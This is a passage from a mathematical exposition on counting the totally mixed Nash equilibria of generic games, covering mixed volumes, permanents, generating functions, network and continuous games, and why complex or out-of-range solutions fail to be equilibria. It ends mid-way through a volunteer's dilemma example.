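In format (3,3,3), each player brings two cards. Either every player passes both cards to the next player around the circle, which can happen in two directions, or every player gives one card to each opponent. In the second case, each player can split the pair in two ways, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deals. The total is 2 + 8 = 10 deals.

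The same reasoning gives a formula for any three players. Let them bring a₁, a₂ and a₃ cards, where aᵢ = dᵢ − 1, and suppose that k of player 1's cards go to player 2. The other a₁ − k go to player 3. Player 2 then needs a₂ − k cards from player 3, and player 3 needs a₃ − a₁ + k cards from player 2. All the remaining cards go to player 1. If C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m, the number of deals is the sum over k of

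C(a₁, k) · C(a₂, a₃ − a₁ + k) · C(a₃, a₂ − k).

For format (2,3,3), the values k = 0 and k = 1 contribute 2 each, so a generic game has 4 solutions. If each of the three players has d strategies, the formula reduces to the sum of C(d−1, k)³ over k. These sums are called Franel numbers, and they equal 2, 10, 56 and 346 for d = 2, 3, 4 and 5.

A much larger example is a generic game with thirteen players and five strategies each. It has as many solutions as there are ways to rearrange a pack of cards so that no position holds a card of the same rank as before, ignoring suits, because a pack has thirteen ranks of four cards each. Ekhad, Koutschan and Zeilberger (2021) give the exact number in the title of their paper, *There are EXACTLY 1493804444499093354916284290188948031229880469556 Ways to Derange a Standard Deck of Cards*. It is about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, while the Bézout number for this format,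 12⁵², is about 1.3 × 10⁵⁶.

### Mixed volume and Bernstein's theorem

McKelvey and McLennan derived their count from a more general theorem that David Bernstein published in 1975. In that theorem, the number of solutions depends on exactly which terms the equations contain.

The exponents of each term in a polynomial give a point. In two unknowns, for example, x²y corresponds to (2, 1) and a constant to (0, 0). The smallest convex shape containing all of a polynomial's points is its Newton polytope. For a polynomial with terms in 1, x, y and xy, it is a square with sides of length 1. For a complete quadratic in x and y, it is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

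To add two shapes, we add every point of one to every point of the other. For example, a square of side 2 plus a square of side 3 is a square of side 5. If we scale N shapes in N dimensions by positive numbers λ₁, ..., λ_N and add them, the volume of the result is a polynomial in the λ's. The coefficient of λ₁λ₂···λ_N is the mixed volume of the shapes. If all the shapes are the same, the mixed volume is N! times the volume of one of them.

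By Bernstein's theorem, N polynomial equations in N unknowns have at most as many isolated solutions with all coordinates nonzero as the mixed volume of their Newton polytopes. The two numbers are equal for generic coefficients. Two complete quadratics have Newton polytopes of area 2, so their mixed volume is 2! × 2 = 4, which is also their Bézout number. Two equations with terms in 1, x, y and xy have Newton polytopes of area 1, so their mixed volume is 2! × 1 = 2, which matches the block count for the earlier example.

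For a game of format (2,2,2), player 1's equation has terms in 1, q, r and qr. In a space with axes for p, q and r, its Newton polytope is a flat square with no extent in the p direction. The squares of players 2 and 3 are flat in the q and r directions. Scaling the three squares by λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ and adding them gives a box whose volume is

(λ₂ + λ₃)(λ₁ + λ₃)(λ₁ + λ₂).

This is the same product as before, with λ in place of h, so the mixed volume is 2. Orzech and Rinard use this argument for any number of players with two strategies each. With n players, the side of the box in player i's direction is the sum of all the λ's except λᵢ, and the coefficient of λ₁λ₂···λₙ in the volume is !n.

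Bernstein's theorem counts only solutions whose coordinates are all nonzero. Generic games have no other solutions, because fixing a coordinate at zero would leave D equations in D − 1 unknowns. The mixed volume of a general game therefore equals its multihomogeneous Bézout number. The mixed volume can be lower if a game's structure removes some terms, for instance when some players do not affect each other's payoffs.

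### How far the Bézout number overshoots

The table compares the two numbers.

| Format | Solutions of a generic game | Bézout number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,2) | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| (2,2,2,2) | 9 | 81 | 11% |
| (2,2,2,2,2) | 44 | 1,024 | 4.3% |
| (2,2,2,2,2,2) | 265 | 15,625 | 1.7% |
| ten players, two strategies each | 1,334,961 | 3,486,784,401 | 0.04% |
| (3,3,3) | 10 | 64 | 16% |
| (5,5,5) | 346 | 4,096 | 8.4% |
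| (3,3,3,3) | 297 | 6,561 | 4.5% |

For players with two strategies each, the ratio of the number of solutions to the Bézout number shrinks roughly like e⁻ⁿ as the number of players n grows. The number of solutions is close to n!/e, and the Bézout number, (n − 1)ⁿ = nⁿ(1 − 1/n)ⁿ, is close to nⁿ/e when n is large. The ratio is therefore about n!/nⁿ, which is approximately √(2πn) · e⁻ⁿ by Stirling's formula. For ten players, this approximation gives 0.036%, and the exact value is 0.038%.

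Adding strategies has a weaker effect than adding players. If each of n players has m + 1 strategies, with n at least 3, Vidunas shows that as m grows the count approaches

√n · (n − 1)^(nm+n−1) / (2πn(n − 2)m)^((n−1)/2).

The Bézout number for the same format is (n − 1)^(nm). For a fixed number of players n, the exact number as a share of the Bézout number is roughly proportional to 1/m^((n − 1)/2). For three players the share is about 0.37/m, which is still about 0.75% when each player has fifty strategies. Giving each of the three players one more strategy multiplies both numbers by roughly 8.

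Even the lower count grows quickly, and it affects how complicated an equilibrium can be. For a generic game, eliminating every unknown but one from the equations leaves a polynomial of degree c(d). In the running example, the polynomial for p is 10p² − 9p + 2, with roots 2/5 and 1/2. For four players with two strategies each, the degree is 9.

Orzech and Rinard prove that such a polynomial need not simplify, even if the game has only one equilibrium. They show that for every n ≥ 4 there is a game with n players, two strategies each and integer payoffs whose only equilibrium is totally mixed. Each probability in that equilibrium is a root of a polynomial of degree !n with integer coefficients, and of no such polynomial of lower degree. All !n + 1 coefficients are nonzero, and the probability cannot be written using only integers, arithmetic and square roots, cube roots and so on. ChatGPT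 5.5 Pro produced most of the proof after they prompted it with the statement of the result.

### Computing the count

Expanding the product of sums by hand soon becomes impractical, but there are several shortcuts. In *Root counts of semi-mixed systems, and an application to counting Nash equilibria*, Emiris and Vidunas express the count using the permanent of a matrix. The permanent has the same terms as the determinant, but with every sign positive. The matrix has a row for each free probability and a column for each equation. An entry is 0 if the probability and the equation belong to the same player, and 1 otherwise. The permanent therefore counts the ways to match every equation with a different free probability belonging to another player. Dividing by (d₁−1)!(d₂−1)!···(dₙ−1)! removes the ordering within each player's block of probabilities and gives c(d).

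For format (3,3,3), dividing the permanent, 80, by the product of the factorials, 8, gives 10 again. The number 80 is also the multihomogeneous Bézout number when each of the six unknowns forms its own block. This is a looser bound than the ordinary Bézout number, 64, which comes from putting all six unknowns in one block. The theorem gives a valid bound for any division into blocks, but the bound equals the exact count here only if the blocks match the players.

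Percy MacMahon found a single function that contains the counts for all formats with a given number of players. According to Ekhad and colleagues, he included it in the article on combinatory analysis that he wrote for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1910. Let e₂ be the sum of all products of two different variables among x₁, ..., xₙ, let e₃ be the sum of all products of three, and so on. Then c(d) is the coefficient of x₁^(d₁−1)···xₙ^(dₙ−1) in the power series of

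1 / (1 − e₂ − 2e₃ − ... − (n − 1)eₙ).

For three players, with variables x, y and z, the function is 1/(1 − t), where t = xy + xz + yz + 2xyz. Its power series is 1 + t + t² + t³ + ... . For format (2,2,2) we need the coefficient of xyz, which appears only in t, with coefficient 2. For (3,3,3) we need the coefficient of x²y²z². In t², the product of 2xyz with itself contributes 4. In t³, the product of xy, xz and yz contributes 6, because the three terms can be multiplied in six orders. The total is 10.

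MacMahon counted rearrangements long before Nash defined his equilibrium. Vidunas connects MacMahon's work to games through the master theorem, which equates a coefficient in a product of sums, like the one that defines c(d), with a coefficient of a function like this one.

For large formats, it is faster to use an integral that Shimon Even and Joe Gillis published in 1976. Each player contributes a polynomial in x that depends only on their number of strategies. The polynomial is x − 1 for two strategies and x²/2 − 2x + 1 for three. Up to sign, these are the Laguerre polynomials. The count is the integral from 0 to infinity of the product of these polynomials and e⁻ˣ. Since the integral of xᵏe⁻ˣ is k!, we can compute the count by expanding the product of the polynomials and replacing each xᵏ with k!. For format (2,2,2), (x − 1)³ = x³ − 3x² + 3x − 1 becomes 6 − 6 + 3 − 1 = 2. Ekhad and colleagues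 used this method to compute the 49-digit number for the pack of cards in 0.123 seconds.

The count for four players follows from counts for three. Vidunas splits the players into two pairs, adds the same fictitious player with k + 1 strategies to each pair, multiplies the two counts, and sums the products over k. For (3,3,3,3), the counts for k = 0 to 4 are 1, 4, 10, 12 and 6, and their squares add to 297.

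Finding c(d) from the product of sums is much faster than computing a mixed volume directly from the polytopes. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (Connelly, Galgano and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses the product of sums. For format (3,3,3), it found c(d) in about 0.02 seconds and listed the ten deals in about 0.05 seconds, while a general mixed-volume routine did not finish in a reasonable time.

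### When one player has too many strategies

The number of solutions can be zero. In format (2,2,4), player 3 has three indifference equations, but they contain only two unknowns, p and q, the free probabilities of players 1 and 2. Three generic equations in two unknowns have no common solution. In the card game, this corresponds to player 3 bringing three cards when the opponents can take only two of them.

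In general, a format is balanced if no player's dᵢ − 1 exceeds the sum of the others'. Abo and colleagues prove that c(d) is zero exactly when the format is unbalanced, so a generic game of an unbalanced format has no totally mixed equilibrium. If the format is balanced, a generic game has at least one candidate, which may or may not be an equilibrium. With two players, only formats with equal numbers of strategies are balanced, so (2,3) is unbalanced.

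If one player's dᵢ − 1 equals the sum of the others', the format is only just balanced. That player must receive all of the opponents' cards, and the opponents divide that player's cards among themselves. The count is then (dᵢ − 1)! divided by the product of the other players' (dⱼ − 1)!. For format (2,2,3), the count is 2!/(1! · 1!) = 2.

An unbalanced game can still have a totally mixed equilibrium if its payoffs are special. Abo and colleagues show that the games whose equations have any solution form a set with fewer dimensions than the set of all games of that format. The difference in dimension is the largest dᵢ − 1 minus the sum of the other dᵢ − 1 values. For (2,2,4) it is 3 − 2 = 1, so a single polynomial condition of degree 6 on the payoffs determines whether the equations have a solution.

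The balance condition also restricts equilibria that leave some strategies unused, because each is a totally mixed equilibrium of the smaller game containing only the strategies in use. If the original game is generic, that smaller game must have a balanced format. In a generic game of format (2,2,10), player 3 therefore uses at most three strategies in any equilibrium, and only one if both opponents play pure strategies.

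In a generic game of format (2,2,2), no equilibrium has exactly one player mixing, because that player's indifference equation would contain no unknowns and would require two payoffs to be equal. This rules out all 12 edges of the cube of strategy profiles, leaving 15 of the 27 combinations of supports. For format (3,3,3), the corresponding condition leaves 181 of 343 combinations.

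## Symmetric games, network games and games with continuous choices

The counts so far apply to games whose payoffs can take any values independently. In many games the payoffs follow a pattern, for example because the players are interchangeable or each player affects only a few others. Such a pattern can put a game in the exceptional set for its format, where the equations may have a different number of solutions.

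### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, all n players have the same m strategies. A player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many of the others choose each strategy. A symmetric equilibrium is one in which every player uses the same mixture. Finding a totally mixed one means solving m − 1 indifference equations in m − 1 free probabilities, because the equations and probabilities are the same for every player.

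When all players use the same probabilities, a product such as qr becomes a square, so the equations can contain the powers that are missing in general games. With three players and three strategies, for example, a player's two opponents can be spread over the strategies in six ways, and a complete quadratic in two unknowns has six terms, so we can produce any quadratic by choosing the payoffs for those six cases. The same is true for any number of players n and strategies m. A generic symmetric game therefore has as many symmetric solutions as its ordinary Bézout number, (n − 1)^(m − 1).

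| Players | Strategies each | Symmetric solutions | All solutions of a general game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 297 |

As an example, take four players with two strategies each. Suppose that the first strategy earns −9, 13, −13 or 9 more than the second when 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the other players use it. If everyone plays the first strategy with probability x, the indifference equation is

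−9(1−x)³ + 39x(1−x)² − 39x²(1−x) + 9x³ = 3(4x−1)(2x−1)(4x−3) = 0.

The game has three symmetric totally mixed equilibria, at x = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The derangement count gives nine candidates in total, and the other six are not symmetric. In each of these, two players have the "probability" 1/2 + i/(4√3) and the other two have 1/2 − i/(4√3). There are six ways to choose the first pair.

If the payoff differences are instead −7, 3, −3 and 7, the equation for x has only one real root, x = 1/2. The six asymmetric candidates are now real, and in each, two players use the first strategy with probability 1/4 and the other two use it with probability 3/4. This game has seven totally mixed equilibria, and a search for symmetric ones would find only one.

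### Evolutionary games

Biologists use the same equations to describe populations. The variables x₁, ..., x_m are the shares of individuals that use each strategy, and individuals meet at random in groups of n. In the standard model, a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. When all m strategies are present, their shares stay constant only if every strategy earns the same. Biologists call such a state an internal equilibrium.

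*Evolving synergetic interactions* gives the bound (n − 1)^(m − 1) for isolated internal equilibria and contrasts it with games between pairs, which have at most one. In its model, individuals interact in pairs within groups that last for different lengths of time. An individual's total payoff depends on how long its group lasts, which turns the pairwise game into a game with many players that can have many more equilibria.

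Games can reach this bound for any number of players and strategies. Since any polynomials of degree n − 1 can occur, we can make each equation a product of n − 1 factors in a single unknown. With four players and three strategies, the equations could be

(x − 0.1)(x − 0.2)(x − 0.3) = 0

(y − 0.1)(y − 0.2)(y − 0.3) = 0.

The equations have nine solutions, all of them valid mixtures, because x + y is never more than 0.6 and the third strategy takes the rest. *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games* includes a game of this size with nine internal equilibria. Four are stable, so the population returns to them after a small disturbance. One is unstable, and the other four are saddle points, which attract the population from some directions and repel it in others.

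With two strategies, Descartes' rule of signs gives an upper bound on the number of internal equilibria. The bound is the number of sign changes in the list of how much more the first strategy earns than the second when 0, 1, ..., n − 1 of the other players use the first. In a volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough and everyone would prefer it to be someone else, the sign changes once, so there is at most one internal equilibrium. Duong, Tran and Han (2018), in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria*, apply the rule to games with random payoffs. The bound is not always reached, since both four-player examples above have three sign changes, but the first has three symmetric solutions between 0 and 1 and the second has only one.

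The bound from Bézout's theorem also depends on how the equations are written. *Proof of the Feldman-Karlin Conjecture on the Maximum Number of Equilibria* (Altenberg, 2010) studies a population with k haplotypes (combinations of gene variants inherited together) under natural selection and recombination. Earlier researchers had applied the theorem to equations of degree 3 and obtained a bound of 3^(k−1). Altenberg rewrote the system with equations of degree 2, which lowered the bound to 2^k. One of the solutions counted in this bound is always at infinity, so there are at most 2^k − 1 equilibria. For five haplotypes, the three bounds are 81, 32 and 31.

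### Games on networks

In a network game, also called a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on certain other players. Suppose four players sit in a ring, each with two strategies, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and those of their two neighbours. Let p, q, r and s be the probabilities that players 1 to 4 play their first strategies. The table has a 1 where an unknown appears in a player's equation and a 0 where it does not.

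| Equation | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As before, the permanent of this matrix counts the ways to match each equation with a different unknown that appears in it. There are two ways to match the equations of players 1 and 3 with q and s, and two ways to match those of players 2 and 4 with p and r, so the permanent is 2 × 2 = 4. If every player affected every other, it would be 9.

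The equations split in the same way. The two equations for players 1 and 3 involve only q and s, and the two for players 2 and 4 involve only p and r. Each pair of equations generically has two solutions, and any solution of one pair can be combined with any solution of the other.

All four can be equilibria. Let the equations of players 1 and 3 be 16qs − 3 = 0 and q + s − 1 = 0, and give players 2 and 4 the same equations in p and r. Then one of q and s is 1/4 and the other is 3/4, and the same is true of p and r.

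Datta proves in *Polynomial Graphs with Applications to Graphical Games, Extensive-Form Games* that the formula from the previous section, the permanent divided by the factorials, also holds for generic games on any network. For four players with three strategies each, the formula gives 297 if each player's payoff depends on all the other players, and 1 if it depends only on the next player around a circle, because every equation is then linear.

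Datta (2004), in *How Many Totally Mixed Nash Equilibria Can Graphical Games Have?*, works through an example with three players in a circle, Alice, Bob and Chris, who choose strategy 1 with probabilities a, b and c. Alice is indifferent when 3b − 1 = 1 − b, Bob when 1 − c = 3 − 5c, and Chris when 4 − 2a = 5 − 4a. The only solution is a = b = c = 1/2. Datta also derives from a theorem of McLennan that, for any network, the permanent formula gives the maximum number of totally mixed equilibria, and that some choice of payoffs reaches this maximum.

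### Which links matter

The card game from the previous section also works for networks, except that each of player i's cards must go to someone who affects player i's payoff. *Algebraic Degree of Network Games* uses and develops an equivalent description.

The first result is a test for whether the number of solutions is positive. For every group of players, the players who affect at least one member of the group must together have at least as many free probabilities as the group has equations. A star network, where three outer players interact only with a central player, fails this test if everyone has two strategies. The outer players have three equations whose only unknown is the central player's probability, so a generic game on this network has no totally mixed equilibrium.

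A computer can run this test quickly, even though there are many groups, by treating it as a maximum-flow problem. Finding the exact number is much harder. It is #P-complete even if every player has two strategies, so a fast method would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. But if the number of players is fixed, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of strategies.

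Adding a link to a network never lowers the number of solutions, and it raises the number by at least as much when other links are present as when they are absent. In the ring of four, linking players 1 and 3 leaves the number at 4, because the equations for players 2 and 4 still use p and r, so those for players 1 and 3 must still use q and s. Linking only players 2 and 4 also leaves the number at 4, but linking both pairs raises it to 9.

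If influence between groups runs in only one direction, their numbers of solutions multiply. Suppose three players, each with two strategies, affect only one another, and a second group of three is affected by the first group and its own members. The first group's equations have two solutions. Substituting either one into the second group's equations leaves a system with two solutions, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 in total. If all six players affected each other, there would be 265.

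A larger example in the paper has four players and the format (4,7,4,7). Each player's payoff depends on two of the other three: player 1's on players 2 and 3, player 2's on 3 and 4, player 3's on 4 and 1, and player 4's on 1 and 2. The number of solutions is

C(3,0)²C(6,0)² + C(3,1)²C(6,1)² + C(3,2)²C(6,2)² + C(3,3)²C(6,3)² = 1 + 324 + 2,025 + 400 = 2,750.

If everyone affected everyone, it would be 935,921.

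The number is also a coefficient in a product of sums, as in a general game, except that player i's sum contains hⱼ only if player j affects player i. Replacing the h's with any positive numbers gives an upper bound on this coefficient. Every term of the expanded product is then positive, so the term we want is at most the whole product, and dividing the product by h₁^(d₁−1)···hₙ^(dₙ−1) gives the bound. Setting every h to 1 gives the ordinary Bézout number, which is 2¹⁸ = 262,144 in this example. The best choice is 1, 2, 1, 2, which gives 3¹⁸/2¹², or about 94,585.

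*Algebraic Degree of Network Games* calls the smallest such bound the capacity of the network and proves that it sets the rate of growth. If we multiply every player's number of free probabilities by t, the number of solutions in the example is approximately

3/(16(πt)^(3/2)) · (3¹⁸/2¹²)ᵗ.

For t = 1 this gives about 3,185, while the exact number is 2,750. At t = 20 the error is less than 1%.

*Tropical Degenerations of Network Games* (Hu, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows how close together the solutions can be. It describes a game with L pairs of players arranged in a ring. Each player has two strategies, and their payoff depends only on the next pair around the ring, whose probabilities we call a and d. In simplified form, one player in each pair has the equation (a − 1)(d − 1) = ε², and the other has a = d. The solutions are a = d = 1 + ε and a = d = 1 − ε. Each pair's probabilities can take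 either value independently, so there are 2ᴸ solutions. With ten pairs there are 1,024, and all of them merge into one point as ε shrinks to zero. For a small positive ε, only one of the 1,024 is an equilibrium, because every other solution includes a value of 1 + ε, which is too large to be a probability.

### Choosing quantities

In many economic models, each player chooses a number, such as a quantity or a price, from a continuous range. If a player's best choice lies inside the range, the derivative of their payoff with respect to that choice is zero. This is the player's first-order condition. If the payoffs are polynomials, the players' first-order conditions form a system of polynomial equations.

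In a game with continuous choices, unlike a finite game, a player's own choice usually appears in their own equation, and it can appear to any power. If n players each choose one number and the payoffs have degree k, there are n equations of degree k − 1, and the Bézout number is (k − 1)ⁿ. Any polynomial of degree k − 1 is the derivative of some payoff function of degree k, so a generic game of this kind has exactly (k − 1)ⁿ complex solutions. Economic models often have fewer solutions because many terms are missing.

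In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Suppose that two firms produce x and y at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 10 − (x + y)². The first firm's profit is x(8 − (x + y)²), which has degree 3. The first-order conditions are

8 − (x + y)² − 2x(x + y) = 0

8 − (x + y)² − 2y(x + y) = 0.

Their Bézout number is 2 × 2 = 4. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that either x + y = 0 or x = y. If x + y = 0, both equations become 8 = 0, which is impossible. If x = y, we get 8x² = 8, so the finite solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other two solutions are at infinity in the direction x = −y, where the highest-degree parts of both equations are zero. Quantities cannot be negative, so only (1, 1) remains, with a price of 6 and a profit of 4 for each firm.

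The best choice may also lie at the end of the range, just as a player in a finite game may leave a strategy unused. If the second firm's cost rises to 8 per unit, both solutions of the first-order conditions contain a negative quantity. In equilibrium, the second firm produces nothing and the first produces √(8/3), or about 1.63. The price is about 7.33, below the second firm's cost. The second firm's equation becomes an inequality, which holds when producing a little is not profitable.

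### Why a solution must also be a global best reply

A first-order condition holds at a minimum of the payoff as well as at a maximum. That maximum may be only local, so a distant choice may give a higher payoff. In a finite game, this problem does not arise for strategies inside the support, because a player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities.

*Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies* (Judd, Renner and Schmedders, 2012) gives an example with two firms that set prices. Each firm has some customers who want only its product, and both compete for 2,700 price-sensitive customers who want some of both products. A firm can charge a high price and rely on its own customers, or charge a low price and sell to the larger market.

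The profit formulas contain a square root. Judd and colleagues replace it with a new unknown and add an equation that defines the unknown, which gives three polynomial equations of degrees 6, 10 and 10.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Bézout number | 600 |
| Multihomogeneous Bézout number, each unknown in its own block | 182 |
| Finite complex solutions | 62 |
| Real solutions | 18 |
| Solutions with all values positive | 9 |
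| Solutions where each firm's profit is at a local maximum | 4 |
| Equilibria | 2 |

The number 182 is also the permanent of the matrix with rows (2, 2, 2), (7, 0, 3) and (0, 7, 3). Each entry is the degree of one equation in one of the unknowns. Emiris and Vidunas show that the permanent formula works for equations of any degree if the matrix is defined this way.

For the last step in the table, Judd and colleagues hold one firm's price fixed and find every solution of the other firm's first-order condition. The other firm's best reply must be among these solutions, so they only need to compare the profits at each. In one of the four remaining candidates, both firms charge 1.757 and earn about 505. This is not an equilibrium, because a firm that switched to 25.22 would earn about 607. In another, both charge 22.987, and either firm would gain by charging a low price instead. In the two equilibria,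 one firm charges 2.168 and the other charges 25.157.

The number of equilibria depends on the size of the shared market. With up to 2,470 price-sensitive customers, there is one equilibrium, in which both firms charge high prices. With 2,481 to 3,020 customers there are two, and with 3,318 or more there is one, in which both prices are low. Between these ranges, the game has no equilibrium in which each firm charges a definite price. Nash's existence theorem does not rule this out, because it covers finite games and allows players to randomise. The number of real solutions changes separately from the number of equilibria. When the market shrinks from 2,700 customers to 1,000, there are still 62 finite solutions, but only 14 are real.

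Judd and colleagues also study a Cournot game with nonlinear demand in which firms lower their costs by producing more, so the equations depend on the firms' current costs. When both firms have reached the lowest cost, the Bézout number is 216 and the multihomogeneous number is 44. When both are one step above it, the numbers are 1,176 and 364, and there are 152 finite solutions. In every case they solved, only one solution was real and positive, so the equilibrium is unique.

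The global check is unnecessary if each player's payoff is a concave function of their own choice, because any point where the derivative is zero is then a global maximum. The Cournot example with equal costs has this property, since the second derivative of the first firm's profit is −6x − 4y, which is never positive for quantities of zero or more. However, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* that deciding whether a game is concave is NP-hard in general once a payoff has degree 3 or more in the player's own choices. They also give a series of increasingly powerful polynomial-time tests. The tests check whether a polynomial can be expressed in terms of sums of squares, which would prove that it is never negative, and almost every concave game passes one of them.

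## Why a solution may fail to be an equilibrium

A solution is an equilibrium only if its coordinates are real numbers and valid probabilities, and the best-reply inequalities hold.

The tests come in this order because inequalities have no meaning for complex numbers, and because an expected payoff is an average only if its weights are probabilities. A totally mixed profile has no unused strategies, so the best-reply inequalities do not apply to it, and every admissible solution of the full game's indifference equations is an equilibrium.

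### Complex solutions come in pairs

The conjugate of a complex number a + bi is a − bi, so a real number is its own conjugate. The conjugate of a sum is the sum of the conjugates, and the same holds for products. For example, the product of 2 + i and 1 − 3i is 5 − 5i, and the product of their conjugates, 2 − i and 1 + 3i, is 5 + 5i.

The left side of each indifference equation is built from the unknowns and real payoffs using only addition and multiplication. If we replace every coordinate of a solution with its complex conjugate, the left side also changes to its conjugate. The conjugate of 0 is 0, so the equations still hold. Solutions with a non-real coordinate therefore come in conjugate pairs, and neither solution in a pair can be an equilibrium because probabilities are real.

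A generic game with four players and two strategies each has nine candidates, so 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 of them are real. A generic game with three players and three strategies each has ten candidates, and possibly none are real.

Pairing also helps to identify real solutions numerically. A computer may return a coordinate such as 0.4 + 0.000000001i, whose imaginary part could be genuine or a rounding error. If we can prove that only one solution lies within a given distance of a real point, that solution must be real, because otherwise its conjugate would be a second solution at the same distance.

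### How equilibria appear and disappear

A family of games of format (2,2,2) shows how candidates can fail each of the first two tests. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities with which the players use their first strategies, and let c be a fixed number. Suppose that the first strategy earns more than the second by

x₂x₃ − c for player 1,

x₁ − x₃ for player 2,

x₁ + x₂ − 1 for player 3.

We can think of c as the cost to player 1 of using the first strategy, which brings a benefit of 1 if both other players also use their first strategies. Player 1's second strategy has a payoff of 0.

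Setting the second and third expressions to zero gives x₃ = x₁ and x₂ = 1 − x₁. The first then becomes x₁(1 − x₁) = c, or

x₁² − x₁ + c = 0,

whose roots are (1 ± √(1 − 4c))/2. Every game in the family has two candidates, counted with multiplicity, but the number of totally mixed equilibria depends on c.

| c | Candidates (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Totally mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| −3/4 | (3/2, −1/2, 3/2) and (−1/2, 3/2, −1/2) | 0 |
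| 3/16 | (3/4, 1/4, 3/4) and (1/4, 3/4, 1/4) | 2 |
| 1/4 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), with multiplicity 2 | 1 |
| 5/16 | (1/2 + i/4, 1/2 − i/4, 1/2 + i/4) and its conjugate | 0 |

There are two totally mixed equilibria whenever c is between 0 and 1/4. If c is above 1/4, the candidates are complex. When players 2 and 3 are both indifferent, the probability that both use their first strategies is x₁(1 − x₁), which is never more than 1/4, so player 1 cannot be indifferent if c is larger than that. If c is negative, player 1's first strategy is better than the second whatever the others do, so player 1 never mixes. Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in both cases, but it is one where at least one player uses only one strategy.

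The two equilibria disappear when c rises above 1/4 because the solutions become complex, and when c falls below 0 because the solutions, though still real and distinct, are no longer probabilities. At c = 0.2499, the values of x₁ are 0.49 and 0.51. They meet at c = 1/4, and at c = 0.2501 they are 0.5 + 0.01i and 0.5 − 0.01i. When c falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the smaller value of x₁ moves from about 0.0101 to −0.0099 and the larger from about 0.9899 to 1.0099.

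In another game of this format, Connelly and colleagues vary a parameter e in the first player's payoffs. If w is the probability that the third player uses their second strategy, the indifference equations reduce to

12w² + (2e − 12)w + 3 = 0.

The game has two totally mixed equilibria when e is between −3/2 and 0, a double one at e = 0, and none for any other value. When e is between 0 and 12, there are none because the roots are complex. When e is 12 or more, there are none because the roots are real but negative.

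Below −3/2, one value of w is greater than 1, so it cannot be a probability. The two roots always multiply to 1/4, so the other is less than 1/4. That value could be a probability, but the second player's corresponding probability, 1 − 1/(4w), is then negative, so this candidate fails because of a different player.

### Real solutions outside the range

A real solution to the equations can include numbers below 0 or above 1, which cannot be probabilities. The equations require a player's probabilities to add up to 1, but 3/2 and −1/2 also meet that requirement.

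In fact, we can move a game's solutions out of range without changing their number. If we replace p with p − 1 in the equations of the running example, player 1's equation stays the same because it does not contain p. The other two become

(2p − 3)(12r − 4) = 0

26pq − 8p − 34q + 10 = 0.

Each polynomial is still linear in each probability, so it is the payoff difference of some game. The solutions move from p = 2/5 and p = 1/2 to p = 7/5 and p = 3/2, with q and r unchanged. The new game has the same number of candidates as the running example but no totally mixed equilibrium. We can put a real solution anywhere we like by shifting and stretching each player's unknown.

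Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, give a three-player game with one solution inside the range and one outside. Each player has two strategies, and every payoff is 0, 1 or 2. The indifference equations are

2x₂ − x₂x₃ − 1 = 0

x₁x₃ − x₁ − 2x₃ + 1 = 0

3x₁x₂ − 1 = 0.

Eliminating x₁ and x₂ leaves x₃² + 3x₃ − 1 = 0, so x₃ is (−3 + √13)/2 or (−3 − √13)/2.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
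|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | (7 − √13)/6 ≈ 0.57 | (7 + √13)/18 ≈ 0.59 | (−3 + √13)/2 ≈ 0.30 |
| Rejected solution | (7 + √13)/6 ≈ 1.77 | (7 − √13)/18 ≈ 0.19 | (−3 − √13)/2 ≈ −3.30 |

The rejected solution has a valid value for x₂, so it is not enough to check one player's coordinates.

Replacing √13 with −√13 throughout turns one solution into the other. As with complex conjugates, this replacement preserves addition and multiplication, so any polynomial equation with rational coefficients that holds for one solution also holds for the other. The game's equations are of this kind because its payoffs are whole numbers. Adding more such equations cannot exclude the solution that isn't an equilibrium while keeping the one that is, but the inequality x₃ > 0 does.

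Orzech and Rinard also quote an earlier three-player game by Bilò and Mavronicolas, with whole-number payoffs from 0 to 3. Its only equilibrium has x₁ = (25 − √409)/12, x₂ = (13 + √409)/60 and x₃ = (21 − √409)/2, or about 0.40, 0.55 and 0.39. Changing the sign of √409 gives about 3.77, −0.12 and 20.61, which this time are all out of range.

With more players, a candidate can come closer to passing and still fail. Orzech and Rinard describe a four-player game with two strategies each whose only equilibrium is totally mixed, at about (0.529, 0.846, 0.523, 0.320). The third player's payoff difference does not depend on the second player, which lowers the number of candidates from nine to six. In these six candidates, x₁ takes the six values that solve

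7z⁶ − 42z⁵ + 89z⁴ − 83z³ + 40z² − 10z + 1 = 0.

Four of the roots are complex. The two real roots, about 0.529 and 0.266, could both be probabilities. But the solution with x₁ ≈ 0.266 has x₂ ≈ 0.11, x₃ ≈ 1.35 and x₄ ≈ 0.42, so it fails only because x₃ is greater than 1.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose five players face a volunteer's dilemma in which each gets a benefit of 16 if anyone volunteers, and volunteering costs 1. A volunteer earns 15 whatever the others do. A player who does not volunteer earns 16 if someone else volunteers and 0 otherwise.

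If each of the others volunteers with probability p, the probability that all four hold back is (1 − p)⁴. A player is indifferent when

15 = 16(1 − (1 − p)⁴),

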